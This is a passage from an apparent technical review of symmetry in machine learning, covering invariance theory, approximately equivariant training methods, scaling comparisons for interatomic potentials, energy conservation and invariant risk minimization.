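Here V is the volume of the space of orbits, d is its dimension, and s is now the smoothness of the true function, measured by how many well-behaved derivatives it has. A finite group of size |G| divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by |G|. If d = 2 and s = 2, the exponent is 2/3, so invariance to the four quarter turns reduces the error about 2.5-fold. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

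A continuous group can also lower the dimension. Three points in space have nine coordinates, but a property unaffected by moving or rotating them together depends only on the three side lengths of the triangle they form. If s = 5, the exponent rises from 0.53 to 0.77, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 20 times as much data instead of about 80 times.

For a set of ten objects whose order doesn't matter, the formula gives a gain equivalent to 3.6 million times as many examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) derives the gain at a given sample size and finds that it approaches this factor, the size of the group, only as the dataset becomes very large. This may be because a method with little data can learn only simple functions, for which invariance saves less. For example, a linear function of ten numbers has ten free weights,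 and invariance to reordering reduces them to one, which is a saving of only a factor of ten.

These theorems leave out two difficulties that matter in practice, optimisation and approximate symmetry. Least squares and kernel regression have exact solutions, but gradient descent on a symmetric network can get stuck, as it did in Xie and Smidt's teacher–student experiment. The proofs also assume that the true function obeys the symmetry exactly. The theorems don't compare networks at equal compute either, and that comparison matters most for large models.

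A small network with tied weights can still fit its training data if the classes are arranged simply. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, bound the size a shift-invariant network needs to fit a two-class dataset perfectly. The bound treats shifted copies of an image as one point and depends on how the two classes are arranged relative to each other, not on the number of images. The proof constructs the network with a randomised algorithm and threshold units, so it does not show that gradient descent would find such a network.

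### Symmetries that the task does not have

A digit classifier that ignores 180-degree rotation cannot reliably distinguish a 6 from a 9. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, use digits to define three relations between a built-in symmetry and a task:

- **Correct:** the transformed input also occurs in the data, and its label changes as the symmetry predicts. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0.
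- **Incorrect:** the transformed input occurs in the data with a label that contradicts the symmetry. A 6 becomes a 9.
- **Extrinsic:** the transformed input never occurs in the data. Nobody writes a 4 upside down.

One dataset can contain all three, so Wang and colleagues apply the definitions to each pair of an input and a transformation.

Building in a symmetry that the true labels don't have can make some error unavoidable. An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the most probable label in that orbit. It then misclassifies every input in the orbit that has a different label. The total probability of these inputs, summed over all orbits, is the lowest possible error rate.

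In one of their examples, a transformation swaps two inputs that have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, and also swaps two other inputs that share a label. The best invariant classifier gives both inputs in the first pair the label of the more common one, so it is wrong 30% of the time. Similarly, if 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of a digit dataset, and every 6 turned upside down is an equally common 9, a classifier invariant to that rotation has an error rate of at least 10%. The minimum should be lower for real handwriting, since many people write a 9 with a straight stem.

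When the output is a number, the best invariant prediction is the average of the true values over the orbit, and the lowest error an invariant model can reach is the variance around that average. The loss of 2 that remained under the exact constraint in the two-weight problem is an example of this limit. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends these lower bounds to calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

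The error floors assume a network that can represent any function with the symmetry, and such a network can reach them. Wang and colleagues also found that the errors of trained networks were close to these floors, so a designer who can estimate how often labels conflict within an orbit can predict before training how much error a symmetry will cause.

Extrinsic symmetry does not raise the minimum possible error, because the conflicting inputs never occur. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) argued that extrinsic symmetry may help learning, while incorrect symmetry necessarily harms it. Wang and colleagues later showed that extrinsic symmetry can also be harmful.

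This can happen in the two-weight problem if the second example is changed to the input (0, 2) with the answer 6. The weights 1 and 3 still fit both examples, and neither input is a swapped copy of the other, but requiring w₁ = w₂ raises the best loss from 0 to 3.2. A nonlinear invariant network could fit both examples because their inputs have different sums, so the harm here comes from combining the symmetry with a network that is too simple.

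### Invariance learned from data

A network trained with augmentation can classify rotated images correctly without being invariant. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compared tied weights, augmentation, and a penalty on differences between the network's raw class scores for an image and its transformed copies. The experiments used handwritten digits and two groups of transformations: the four quarter turns, and three sideways shifts that wrap around the edge.

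They also computed saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influences the decision. They rotated the maps back to a common orientation and measured the similarity between them, which is 1 if the network relies on the same parts of the digit in every orientation.

| Group | Method | Accuracy | Change in raw scores | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | Tied weights | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
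| Rotations | Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotations | Penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Tied weights | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts | Penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The network trained with augmentation was nearly as accurate as the one with tied weights, but its saliency maps differed greatly between orientations. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it learned separate features for each orientation. Its invariance deteriorated quickly when the distribution of test images shifted. Invariance learned with the penalty held even under severe shifts, but the penalty reduced accuracy by about 6 points on rotations and 3 on translations.

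They attribute this loss to an effect they call spectral decay, in which the network becomes less sensitive to transformations by becoming less sensitive to everything. Their proof covers a linear network f(x) = Wx trained only on the penalty, for one input x and one transformation G. Gradient flow then shrinks W's response to the difference x − Gx and leaves its response to perpendicular directions unchanged, so the spectral norm of W cannot grow. This does not explain the lost accuracy, because invariance requires removing the response to x − Gx. The evidence for a general loss of sensitivity comes from their experiments with nonlinear networks, where the spectral norm fell.

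Later theory identifies conditions under which augmentation does produce genuine symmetry. Prompted by these experiments, Duan and Montúfar found that full augmentation in linear networks matches built-in invariance on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) gives a guarantee for nonlinear networks, but only for the average of many independently trained networks, whose individual departures from symmetry can cancel out. Its analysis also covers SGD with randomly chosen transformations, since full augmentation is impractical for large groups and impossible for infinite ones.

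Measurements inside single networks still find only partial symmetry. *SEIS* (2026) scores how equivariant or invariant each layer's activations are to transformations such as rotation and scaling. In a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, augmentation raised the invariance score at the narrowest layer from about 0.09 to 0.18. It also raised the equivariance score from about 0.44 to 0.63 in an early layer of the part that rebuilds the full-size image. Augmentation therefore strengthens whichever property a layer needs. However, a designer who requires invariance on unfamiliar inputs has better reason to rely on tied weights.

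### Starting loose and tightening

A network can gain from freedom during training even if the final version must be exactly symmetric. Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, propose Adaptive Constrained Equivariance (ACE), which adds an unconstrained branch to each equivariant layer:

layer i = equivariant part + γᵢ × unconstrained part.

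The network is exactly equivariant when every γᵢ is zero. ACE treats γᵢ = 0 as a constraint and enforces it with the multiplier method from the previous section. Each γᵢ starts at 1 and each multiplier λᵢ at 0. Training then repeats three updates:

1. Take a gradient step on the weights to reduce the task loss.
2. Move γᵢ downhill on the task loss plus λᵢγᵢ.
3. Add a small multiple of γᵢ to λᵢ.

The longer γᵢ stays positive, the harder its multiplier pushes it towards zero, so the designer does not have to choose a schedule. After training, the designer deletes the unconstrained branches. Manolache and colleagues prove that the resulting change in output shrinks to zero as the final values of γᵢ do, although their bound on this change can grow quickly with depth.

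In predicting the motion of simulated interacting particles, ACE reduced the squared error of the equivariant network SEGNN from 0.0056 to 0.0038. With 5,000 training examples, SEGNN trained with ACE matched the ordinary version trained on 9,000. The extra branches account for much of this gain, since the same flexible network also reached 0.0038 when trained with random rotations instead of ACE. But deleting the branches raised that network's error to 0.0057, while the ACE network stayed at 0.0038 without them. ACE therefore kept the benefit of flexible training in an exactly symmetric network.

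Results on other tasks varied with the architecture. On QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules, ACE improved the predictions of SchNet, a strictly invariant network, for all 12 chemical properties and cut the error for several energies by more than half. It improved SEGNN's predictions for only nine properties, often by less than the variation between runs. ACE also raised accuracy in classifying three-dimensional shapes from 82.2% to 84.0%.

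If the data violate the symmetry, the γᵢ may keep oscillating instead of settling at zero. A second version of ACE therefore requires only that |γᵢ| ≤ uᵢ, where uᵢ is an allowance learned for each layer. A penalty of (ρ/2)uᵢ² discourages large allowances. At the solution, uᵢ equals λᵢ/ρ, so the layers where enforcing symmetry increases the loss most get the largest allowances.

This version greatly reduced the error in predicting a running person's movements from motion-capture data. The strictly equivariant network had an error of 0.353, and training it with the first version of ACE made no difference. Keeping the unconstrained branches reduced the error to 0.326, and learning the allowances reduced it to 0.238. Gravity may be part of the reason, because it distinguishes up from down and so breaks full rotation symmetry. For a walking person, the errors in the same order were 0.085, 0.079,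 0.075 and 0.074, so the allowances added little.

### Limiting asymmetry in the weights

Group averaging can also measure asymmetry without data. Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, penalise ‖W − P(W)‖, the distance between a layer's weights W and their group average P(W). On the ring of four positions, this distance measures how much the weights with the same offset differ from their mean. They prove that the layer's worst violation of equivariance, over all transformations and all inputs of unit length, is between one and two times this distance. For a whole network, the violation is at most a constant times the sum of the layers' distances.

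Averaging over infinitely many rotations becomes simple when functions are described by their frequencies. A function on a circle is a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. An equivariant linear layer cannot turn a wave of one frequency into a wave of another, so projecting a linear layer onto the equivariant ones means setting to zero the weights that connect different frequencies.

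Berndt and Stühmer tested the penalty on simulated smoke plumes in which buoyancy varied with position, breaking the rotation symmetry. In regions absent from the training data, the error was 1.10 for an ordinary convolutional network, 0.76 for a strictly equivariant one and 0.67 for one with a relaxed architecture. Adding the penalty to the relaxed network reduced the error to 0.58. In a similar test with approximate translation symmetry, the penalty made almost no difference.

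They also trained three networks to remove the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans. The penalty slightly improved a standard measure of image fidelity for two networks and worsened it for the third. It had a clearer advantage in speed over an earlier method that penalises differences between outputs for randomly rotated inputs. For one of the networks, one pass through the data took 1,202 seconds with this penalty, 2,011 with the earlier method and 1,108 without any penalty. The earlier method also used twice the memory. Training this network without constraint and projecting its weights only at the end ruined its output, but did not ruin the output of the other two. A practical drawback of the penalty is that designers must derive it anew for each architecture and group.

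A penalty leaves the final degree of symmetry uncertain. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, instead restrict the weights to a subspace that limits the violation. For an invariant layer with one output, the method works as follows:

1. Write a very small transformation, such as a rotation by a tiny angle, as a matrix A that gives the rate of change of the input.
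2. Use a singular value decomposition to split the space of weights into perpendicular directions, each with a number σᵢ that measures how strongly the transformation affects it.
3. Keep only the directions for which σᵢ is below a cut-off b, and train within them.

A cut-off just above zero gives exact invariance, and a large one leaves the weights unconstrained. Rahman and colleagues bound the change in output relative to the size of the weights and the input. For rotations in the plane, their bound is πb plus an approximation error. This relative change cannot exceed 2 when the transformation preserves lengths, so the bound is informative only if b is below about 0.64.

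The method can be applied to pre-trained networks, a practical advantage over specialised equivariant architectures. Rahman and colleagues tried it on several image models, including a vision transformer and a ResNet (a common convolutional design). They report better performance and smaller equivariance errors on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs.

### An approximate symmetry in particle physics

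The laws that govern particle collisions have Lorentz symmetry: they are the same for observers who are rotated or moving at constant velocity relative to each other. The recorded data do not have this symmetry exactly, because a detector is at rest in one frame and misses some particles. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) therefore encouraged the symmetry with a penalty instead of building it in. He trained small transformers to distinguish sprays of particles produced by gluons from those produced by W bosons. The penalty was 0.1 times the squared difference between the network's outputs for a spray and for the same spray as seen by a moving observer.

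On the training task, accuracy was 94.0% with the penalty and 94.2% without. The chance that the classifier ranks a random W boson above a random gluon was 0.9850 with the penalty and 0.9875 without. That second difference is small but several times larger than the variation between runs, so the penalty probably made the classifier slightly worse on this task.

The penalty helped on unfamiliar data. When Z bosons replaced W bosons, it raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.4%, though results with the penalty varied by about that much. When top quarks replaced W bosons, it raised the ranking measure from 0.42 to 0.53. Chance is 0.5, so the classifier was no longer systematically wrong, but it still wasn't useful.

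The network trained with the penalty was also less sensitive to noise in the particles' momenta, and a smaller network could imitate it more accurately. The loss was flatter around its final weights, where the largest curvature was 8% of the value without the penalty. Glowacki interprets these results as signs that the symmetry led to a simpler function. Spectral decay could produce the same results, since a network that responds less to every change in its input would also be smoother and easier to imitate. Comparing the Lorentz penalty with an equally strong penalty based on an unrelated transformation would help separate the two explanations.

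## Whether built-in symmetry still helps at large scale

Building a correct symmetry into a network reduces the training data it needs, but many designers of large models doubt that this matters once data are plentiful. They argue that a big enough network learns the symmetry from examples, so the operations that guarantee it only slow training down. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) connects this view to Richard Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods backed by more computing power tend to overtake designs with human knowledge built in.

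Held-out loss L often falls with training compute C as a power law, L = F/C^γ, where F and γ are constants. Lowering F reduces the loss by the same proportion at every compute budget, while raising γ reduces it by a proportion that grows with compute.

### A twofold advantage at equal compute

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, tested the claim on simulated rigid objects that fall and collide. Each network received the surfaces of three to ten objects, divided into several thousand triangles, at two moments and predicted where every triangle's corners would be at the next moment. Moving or rotating the scene doesn't change the physics, as long as the direction of gravity rotates with it.

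They compared a standard transformer with GATr, a transformer whose features represent geometric objects such as points and rotations. GATr's layers respect every translation, rotation and reflection. Both networks treated the triangles as an unordered set and moved each object rigidly, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the extra symmetry. The training budgets ran from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOPs), with practically unlimited data.

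At every compute budget, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half that of the ordinary one. The fitted curves are 1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one. Taken literally, they imply that the ratio of the ordinary transformer's loss to the equivariant one's shrinks from 2.3 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to 1.8 at 10¹⁹ and reaches 1 near 10²⁷, after which the ordinary transformer would have the lower loss.

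That crossing is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. It lies eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment and depends on a difference of 0.032 between two exponents whose 95% intervals largely overlap (0.213 to 0.284 for the ordinary transformer, 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one). With the same losses at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the curves would cross near 10³⁶ FLOPs if the true difference were half as large, and would never cross if the exponents were equal. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim beyond the range they tested.

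FLOP counts may also overstate GATr's practical advantage. GATr runs many small operations that leave the hardware partly idle, and two networks with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in training time. By the fitted curve, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss, so a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of GATr's advantage. Brehmer and colleagues think better code could reduce the slowdown.

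They also varied the number of distinct examples at a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one when examples were scarce, but augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the examples thousands of times. When there was enough data to train without repeating examples, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still did better for the same compute.

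### A gap that widens with scale

An interatomic potential gives the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from their types and positions. Quantum-mechanical calculations of these values are slow, so chemists train networks to approximate them. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on 34 million samples of neutral molecules, using each sample once.

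All four are message-passing networks, which update each atom's features using those of nearby atoms. All but one have built-in rotation symmetry, and those three represent geometry in different ways. EGNN uses vectors, GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN uses higher-order features that capture finer angular detail, as higher frequencies do for a function on a circle.

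| Network | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| EGNN | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| eSEN | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the unconstrained network's loss by 28% and eSEN's by 60%, so the gap widens with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same pattern when they measured GPU-hours on identical hardware, which partly answers the objection about counting FLOPs. The difference between the two networks also remained large on a more varied dataset that included biomolecules and metal complexes.

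Symmetry alone probably doesn't explain these exponents. EGNN and eSEN both have built-in rotational symmetry, yet their compute exponents are 0.17 and 0.40, a much larger gap than the one between EGNN and the unconstrained network. Within eSEN, raising the highest order of its features from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent. Much of the benefit may come from richer descriptions of geometry, which a network without exact symmetry could also have.

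Ngo and Ravanbakhsh then tried to get the same benefit from a soft constraint. They added a symmetry loss to the unconstrained network, which scored its predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly and the size exponent fell, while the compute exponent did not change. Each example now took six times as much compute to process, so the network did worse at equal compute, by roughly 28% according to the fitted curve. This symmetry loss is essentially data augmentation, so a different penalty that needs less compute might still help. They also tried a penalty based on derivatives, but could not get training to run stably.

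Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotations at test time lowered the loss slightly, with the benefit levelling off at about 32 rotations, but left the size exponent unchanged. When trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, the unconstrained network overfitted without augmentation and recovered the exponent of 0.14 with it. Augmentation worked as well as fresh data, as it had for rigid bodies, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute.

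### Why the two studies differ

Both studies model the loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. If a designer divides a compute budget optimally between the two, the compute exponent is γ = αβ/(α + β). A symmetry therefore makes the loss fall faster with compute only if it raises one exponent without lowering the other too much.

In the rigid-body study, symmetry raised β from 0.38 to 0.73 but lowered α from 0.91 to 0.35, and the two changes roughly cancelled. For molecules, both exponents rose. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that α was low because a small equivariant transformer can already represent free fall and rotation, but further improvement requires detecting collisions precisely, which takes many ordinary features. Forces between atoms vary more smoothly than forces in a collision, so geometric features may continue to help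 as the network grows.

The choice of networks also matters. Brehmer and colleagues compared two similar transformers, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared networks that differ in depth, features and the number of atoms in each message. The unconstrained network in the second study was also basic, and a stronger one might have scaled better.

Neither study trained networks as large as leading models. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained each network on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory, which limited eSEN to 3.7 million parameters, while their largest unconstrained network had 79 million. It is not yet known whether eSEN's steep curve continues for networks a hundred times larger.

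### Large models without built-in rotation symmetry

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is the best-known case against built-in symmetry. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures and relied on data augmentation instead. This shows that a leading model can do without exact symmetry, but not how well an equivariant version would have performed with the same compute and engineering effort.

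Orbital Materials' Orb models take the same approach to interatomic potentials. *Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute et al., 2025) reports versions that compute forces from the predicted energy ("conservative") and versions that predict forces separately ("direct"). The table compares both with three equivariant models on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable. The F1 score combines the share of stable crystals found with the share of "stable" predictions that are correct.

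| Model | F1 score | Error in heat conduction | Steps per second, 1,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | 0.925 | 0.170 | not reported |
| SevenNet | 0.901 | 0.317 | 3.5 |
| MACE | 0.852 | 0.412 | 21.2 |
| Orb-v3, conservative | 0.906 | 0.210 | 28.1 |
| Orb-v3, direct | 0.883 | 0.348 | 125.0 |
| Orb-v3, direct, at most 20 neighbours per atom | 0.877 | 0.668 | 216.5 |

eSEN was the most accurate, but the Orb models came fairly close and ran fast. The fastest version was the only one tested that could handle 100,000 atoms without running out of memory. Simulations need millions of steps in a row, so users may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for such a gain in speed.

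Orb-v3's conservative models do not ignore symmetry. Their training includes a penalty called equigrad, which measures how much the predicted energy E would change under a tiny rotation. Any 3 × 3 matrix G defines a rotation R = exp(G − Gᵀ), and G = 0 means no rotation. The penalty is the squared size of

Δ = ∂E/∂G at G = 0,

where E is the energy predicted for the atoms after rotation by R. If this derivative is zero in every orientation, the energy is the same in every orientation. A conservative model already has to compute derivatives of the energy to obtain forces, so the penalty adds no cost.

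The equigrad penalty made the model's predicted energy about five times less sensitive to rotation. This helped when Rhodes and colleagues calculated heat conduction with a common program that can save time by assuming exact symmetry. With that shortcut, the error was 0.868 for a model trained without equigrad and 0.365 for one trained with it. Without the shortcut, the errors were 0.222 and 0.232, respectively. Equigrad therefore barely affected the model's accuracy, but it made the model safer to use with software written for symmetric models.

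The strongest evidence for unconstrained models comes from Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. They scaled up PET, a network that applies attention to the links between neighbouring atoms and learns rotation symmetry through data augmentation. With 730 million parameters, it had an F1 score of 0.924 on Matbench Discovery, against 0.925 for eSEN, and the lowest error in predicting heat conduction (0.119) of the five leading open models compared. These figures use predictions averaged over a grid of rotations, but the averaging noticeably affected only the measure of accuracy in reproducing crystal structures.

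Bigi and colleagues also trained a 190-million-parameter PET on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and protein fragments. It had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test subsets and lower force errors on five. PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and they estimate that total training compute was similar.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple extrapolation of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves, in which eSEN's advantage over an unconstrained network grows steadily. A likely explanation is that PET's attention layers provide much of the rich geometric description that the basic message-passing network lacked. But the PET results compare finished models, which can differ in size, training schedule and datasets. They show that an unconstrained model can match an equivariant one at this scale, but they don't establish that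 symmetry has stopped helping.

### Which symmetries a network can learn

The models described as unconstrained still have some symmetries built in. PET and Orb use the positions of atoms relative to their neighbours, so shifting a whole molecule does not change the output. They also combine information from neighbours regardless of the order in which they are listed.

Bigi and colleagues explain this choice by estimating how many transformed copies of an example would cover each symmetry, if the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 ångström (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For rotations, they divide the surface of a sphere with a radius of 4 ångströms into patches 0.1 ångström wide:

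4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000 copies.

A large dataset can come close to this, because similar arrangements of atoms already occur in many orientations. Reflection through a point needs only two copies. Reordering 30 neighbours needs 30! copies, about 3 × 10³², which no dataset could supply. Translation is also impractical because it needs about a million copies even for a small repeating crystal cell, and infinitely many for a molecule in open space.

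Ngo and Ravanbakhsh removed more structure. Their message-passing network did worse without translation invariance. A plain transformer that received absolute coordinates, and in which every atom could attend to every other, stopped improving early in training.

Learned rotation symmetry can still cause qualitative errors. One form of titanium has a highly symmetric crystal structure that is unstable at low temperature. In an equivariant model, the forces in this structure cancel exactly, so a search for the lowest energy never leaves it. In PET, which learns the symmetry, small asymmetries in the forces pushed the crystal into a different, more stable structure. This shift can be useful for finding stable materials, but it gives the wrong answer when the goal is to study the symmetric structure. Users can prevent the shift by removing the asymmetric part of the forces.

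### The cost of exact symmetry

Much of the case against equivariant networks is that they need a lot of computation. They combine two higher-order features using a product that mixes their components according to fixed coefficients. For features up to order ℓ, the standard calculation takes a number of operations proportional to ℓ⁵. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, describe an exact alternative that evaluates the features on a grid of directions and reduces the scaling to about ℓ³. They conclude that the product now needs an amount of computation comparable to a network's other main operations, and that this is no longer a reason to abandon exact symmetry. They accept that unconstrained networks may be easier to train.

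Lysogorskiy and colleagues also show how much a network without built-in symmetry may have to learn. A linear model that combines four features of order 2, each with five components, has 5⁴ = 625 coefficients, but only five independent combinations are invariant to rotation. The reduction in coefficients is less clear for nonlinear networks, and Lysogorskiy and colleagues note that Orb-v3 has fewer parameters than several equivariant competitors.

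Designers of equivariant networks often discard features above a certain order to save compute, and this can exclude the right answer even when the symmetry is correct. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained the equivariant network MACE to predict quantities up to order 6 that describe the electrons in slightly disordered gold. MACE generalised well when its own features reached the order of the target. If it had to build the target by multiplying lower-order features, it fitted the training structure but often predicted new ones no better than guessing zero. Versions whose products did not reach the highest orders could not fit those orders at all.

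PET has no such cut-off, and Abbott and colleagues found that larger versions of it made smaller prediction errors and departed less from symmetry. This is direct evidence that larger models learn the symmetry better. The results also count against truncated equivariant networks, but not against equivariance itself, because a version of MACE with features of high enough order succeeded even at a small size.

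Researchers continue to develop both kinds of model. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) presents new equivariant models, and *TrimSO(2)* (2026) proposes a way to train such models faster and with less memory. Creed and colleagues, who consulted leading developers, describe an ongoing debate over whether to build equivariance into models or let them learn it. They report that equivariant networks are more data-efficient, especially on small datasets, but that this advantage often disappears in comparisons that account for their additional parameters.

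### Energy conservation as a second constraint

Forces between atoms obey another invariant. The force on each atom is the negative slope of the total energy with respect to its position, so moving the atoms around any closed loop takes no net work. A conservative model guarantees this but is two to three times slower than a direct model, which does not.

A particle on a spring shows why a small violation matters. Suppose the true force is (−x, −y), which pulls the particle towards the centre, and a model predicts (−x − εy, −y + εx). If the particle has unit mass and circles anticlockwise, the error always pushes it along its path, and each turn adds a fraction 2πε to its energy. With ε = 0.004, the force is wrong by 0.4%, but the energy grows by 2.5% per turn and doubles in about 28 turns.

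*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) measured this kind of error in simulations of water. The matrix J of derivatives of the forces with respect to the positions is symmetric if the forces are conservative, so the error was measured as the size of the antisymmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2, divided by the size of J. This ratio is almost exactly ε for the spring. It was 0.004 for a direct version of PET trained on water and 0.015 for Orb-v2, a general-purpose model.

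In a simulation of water as an isolated system, whose total energy should stay constant, the water warmed by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with the direct PET model and about ten times faster with Orb-v2. Its temperature stayed stable with the conservative PET model. Useful simulations often last thousands of picoseconds, so Bigi and colleagues call direct models useless for this purpose.

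A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities, can remove the excess heat but causes other errors. When it acted strongly on each atom, the water diffused five times more slowly, so the simulation had to run longer, which cancelled the speed advantage of direct forces. When it controlled only the overall temperature, Orb-v2's average was within about one degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

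Augmentation cannot teach a network to conserve energy, because energy conservation is a constraint on the derivatives of the forces, and no transformation of the input expresses it. Penalising the antisymmetric part of J, the matrix of those derivatives, would take a lot of computation, since computing J exactly takes up to three passes through the network per atom. Rotation symmetry is much easier to check and repair. In a molecular simulation, for example, applying a new random rotation at each step prevents symmetry errors from building up.

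Orb-v3's direct versions predict vibrations and heat conduction far better than the earlier direct model Orb-v2 did, and Rhodes and colleagues conclude that neither equivariance nor conservative forces are strictly necessary for a universal potential. But in their test of an isolated system, only the conservative version with unlimited neighbours kept the system's energy constant. The energy drifted in the conservative version limited to 20 neighbours, because the predicted energy jumps slightly when one atom replaces another among the 20.

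### Training without the constraint and restoring it

Designers can use direct forces to speed up training and still finish with a conservative model. Bigi and colleagues first trained PET to predict energies and direct forces, then fine-tuned it so that the derivatives of its energy matched the true forces. The final model was as accurate as one trained conservatively from the start and took much less time to train. The 730-million-parameter PET followed the same two stages. As with the relaxed equivariance in the previous section, the constraint is absent early in training and exact at the end.

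A model that retains both direct and conservative force outputs can also speed up simulations. In a simulation of water, Bigi and colleagues used direct forces at every step and corrected them with conservative forces every eighth step. The simulation ran only about 20% slower than with direct forces alone, and the water's temperatures and motion were almost indistinguishable from those in a fully conservative simulation.

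## Requiring one predictor to work in every environment

Designers can build a symmetry into a network only if they know it, and for most tasks nobody can list every change the network should ignore. They can instead collect data under several conditions and require the network to rely only on relationships that hold in all of them.

### Spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with pictures of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training loss by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then mislabels a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere.

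Held-out pictures from the same source don't expose the problem because they have the same backgrounds, but comparing sources can. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another. The link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Shuffling the two collections together, a common practice, destroys this information.

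Each data source is an environment, meaning a set of conditions with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. The aim is to train one predictor that has a low loss even in its worst environment, which may be one absent from training.

### One classifier for all environments

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) splits the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The risk Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e. IRM solves the problem

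minimise the sum of Rₑ(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in each environment.

With squared error, this means the average label for given feature values is the same in every environment where those values occur. Unlike the invariance f(gx) = f(x) of earlier sections, this condition concerns the relationship between features and labels and involves no known transformation.

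For example, suppose that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both inputs is

(X₁ + σ²X₂)/(1 + σ²).

In an environment with σ² = 10, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91. With σ² = 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95, so no fixed pair of weights is best in both. When X₁ is the only input, its best weight is 1 in both environments. The constraint therefore excludes X₂, even though X₂ greatly reduces the training loss. A predictor that relied on X₂ would be useless in a new environment where something else sets X₂ to a million.

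Checking the constraint exactly requires solving a separate minimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. Φ now outputs the prediction itself, the classifier is the fixed number w = 1, and training minimises the sum over environments of

Rₑ(Φ) + λ(dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)².

For a convex loss, the derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constraint is soft, with a fixed coefficient λ.

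### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a coloured version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green to match its final label, but reversed the colour with a probability of 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour alone therefore predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in the training environments but 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape predicts it with 75% accuracy in all three.

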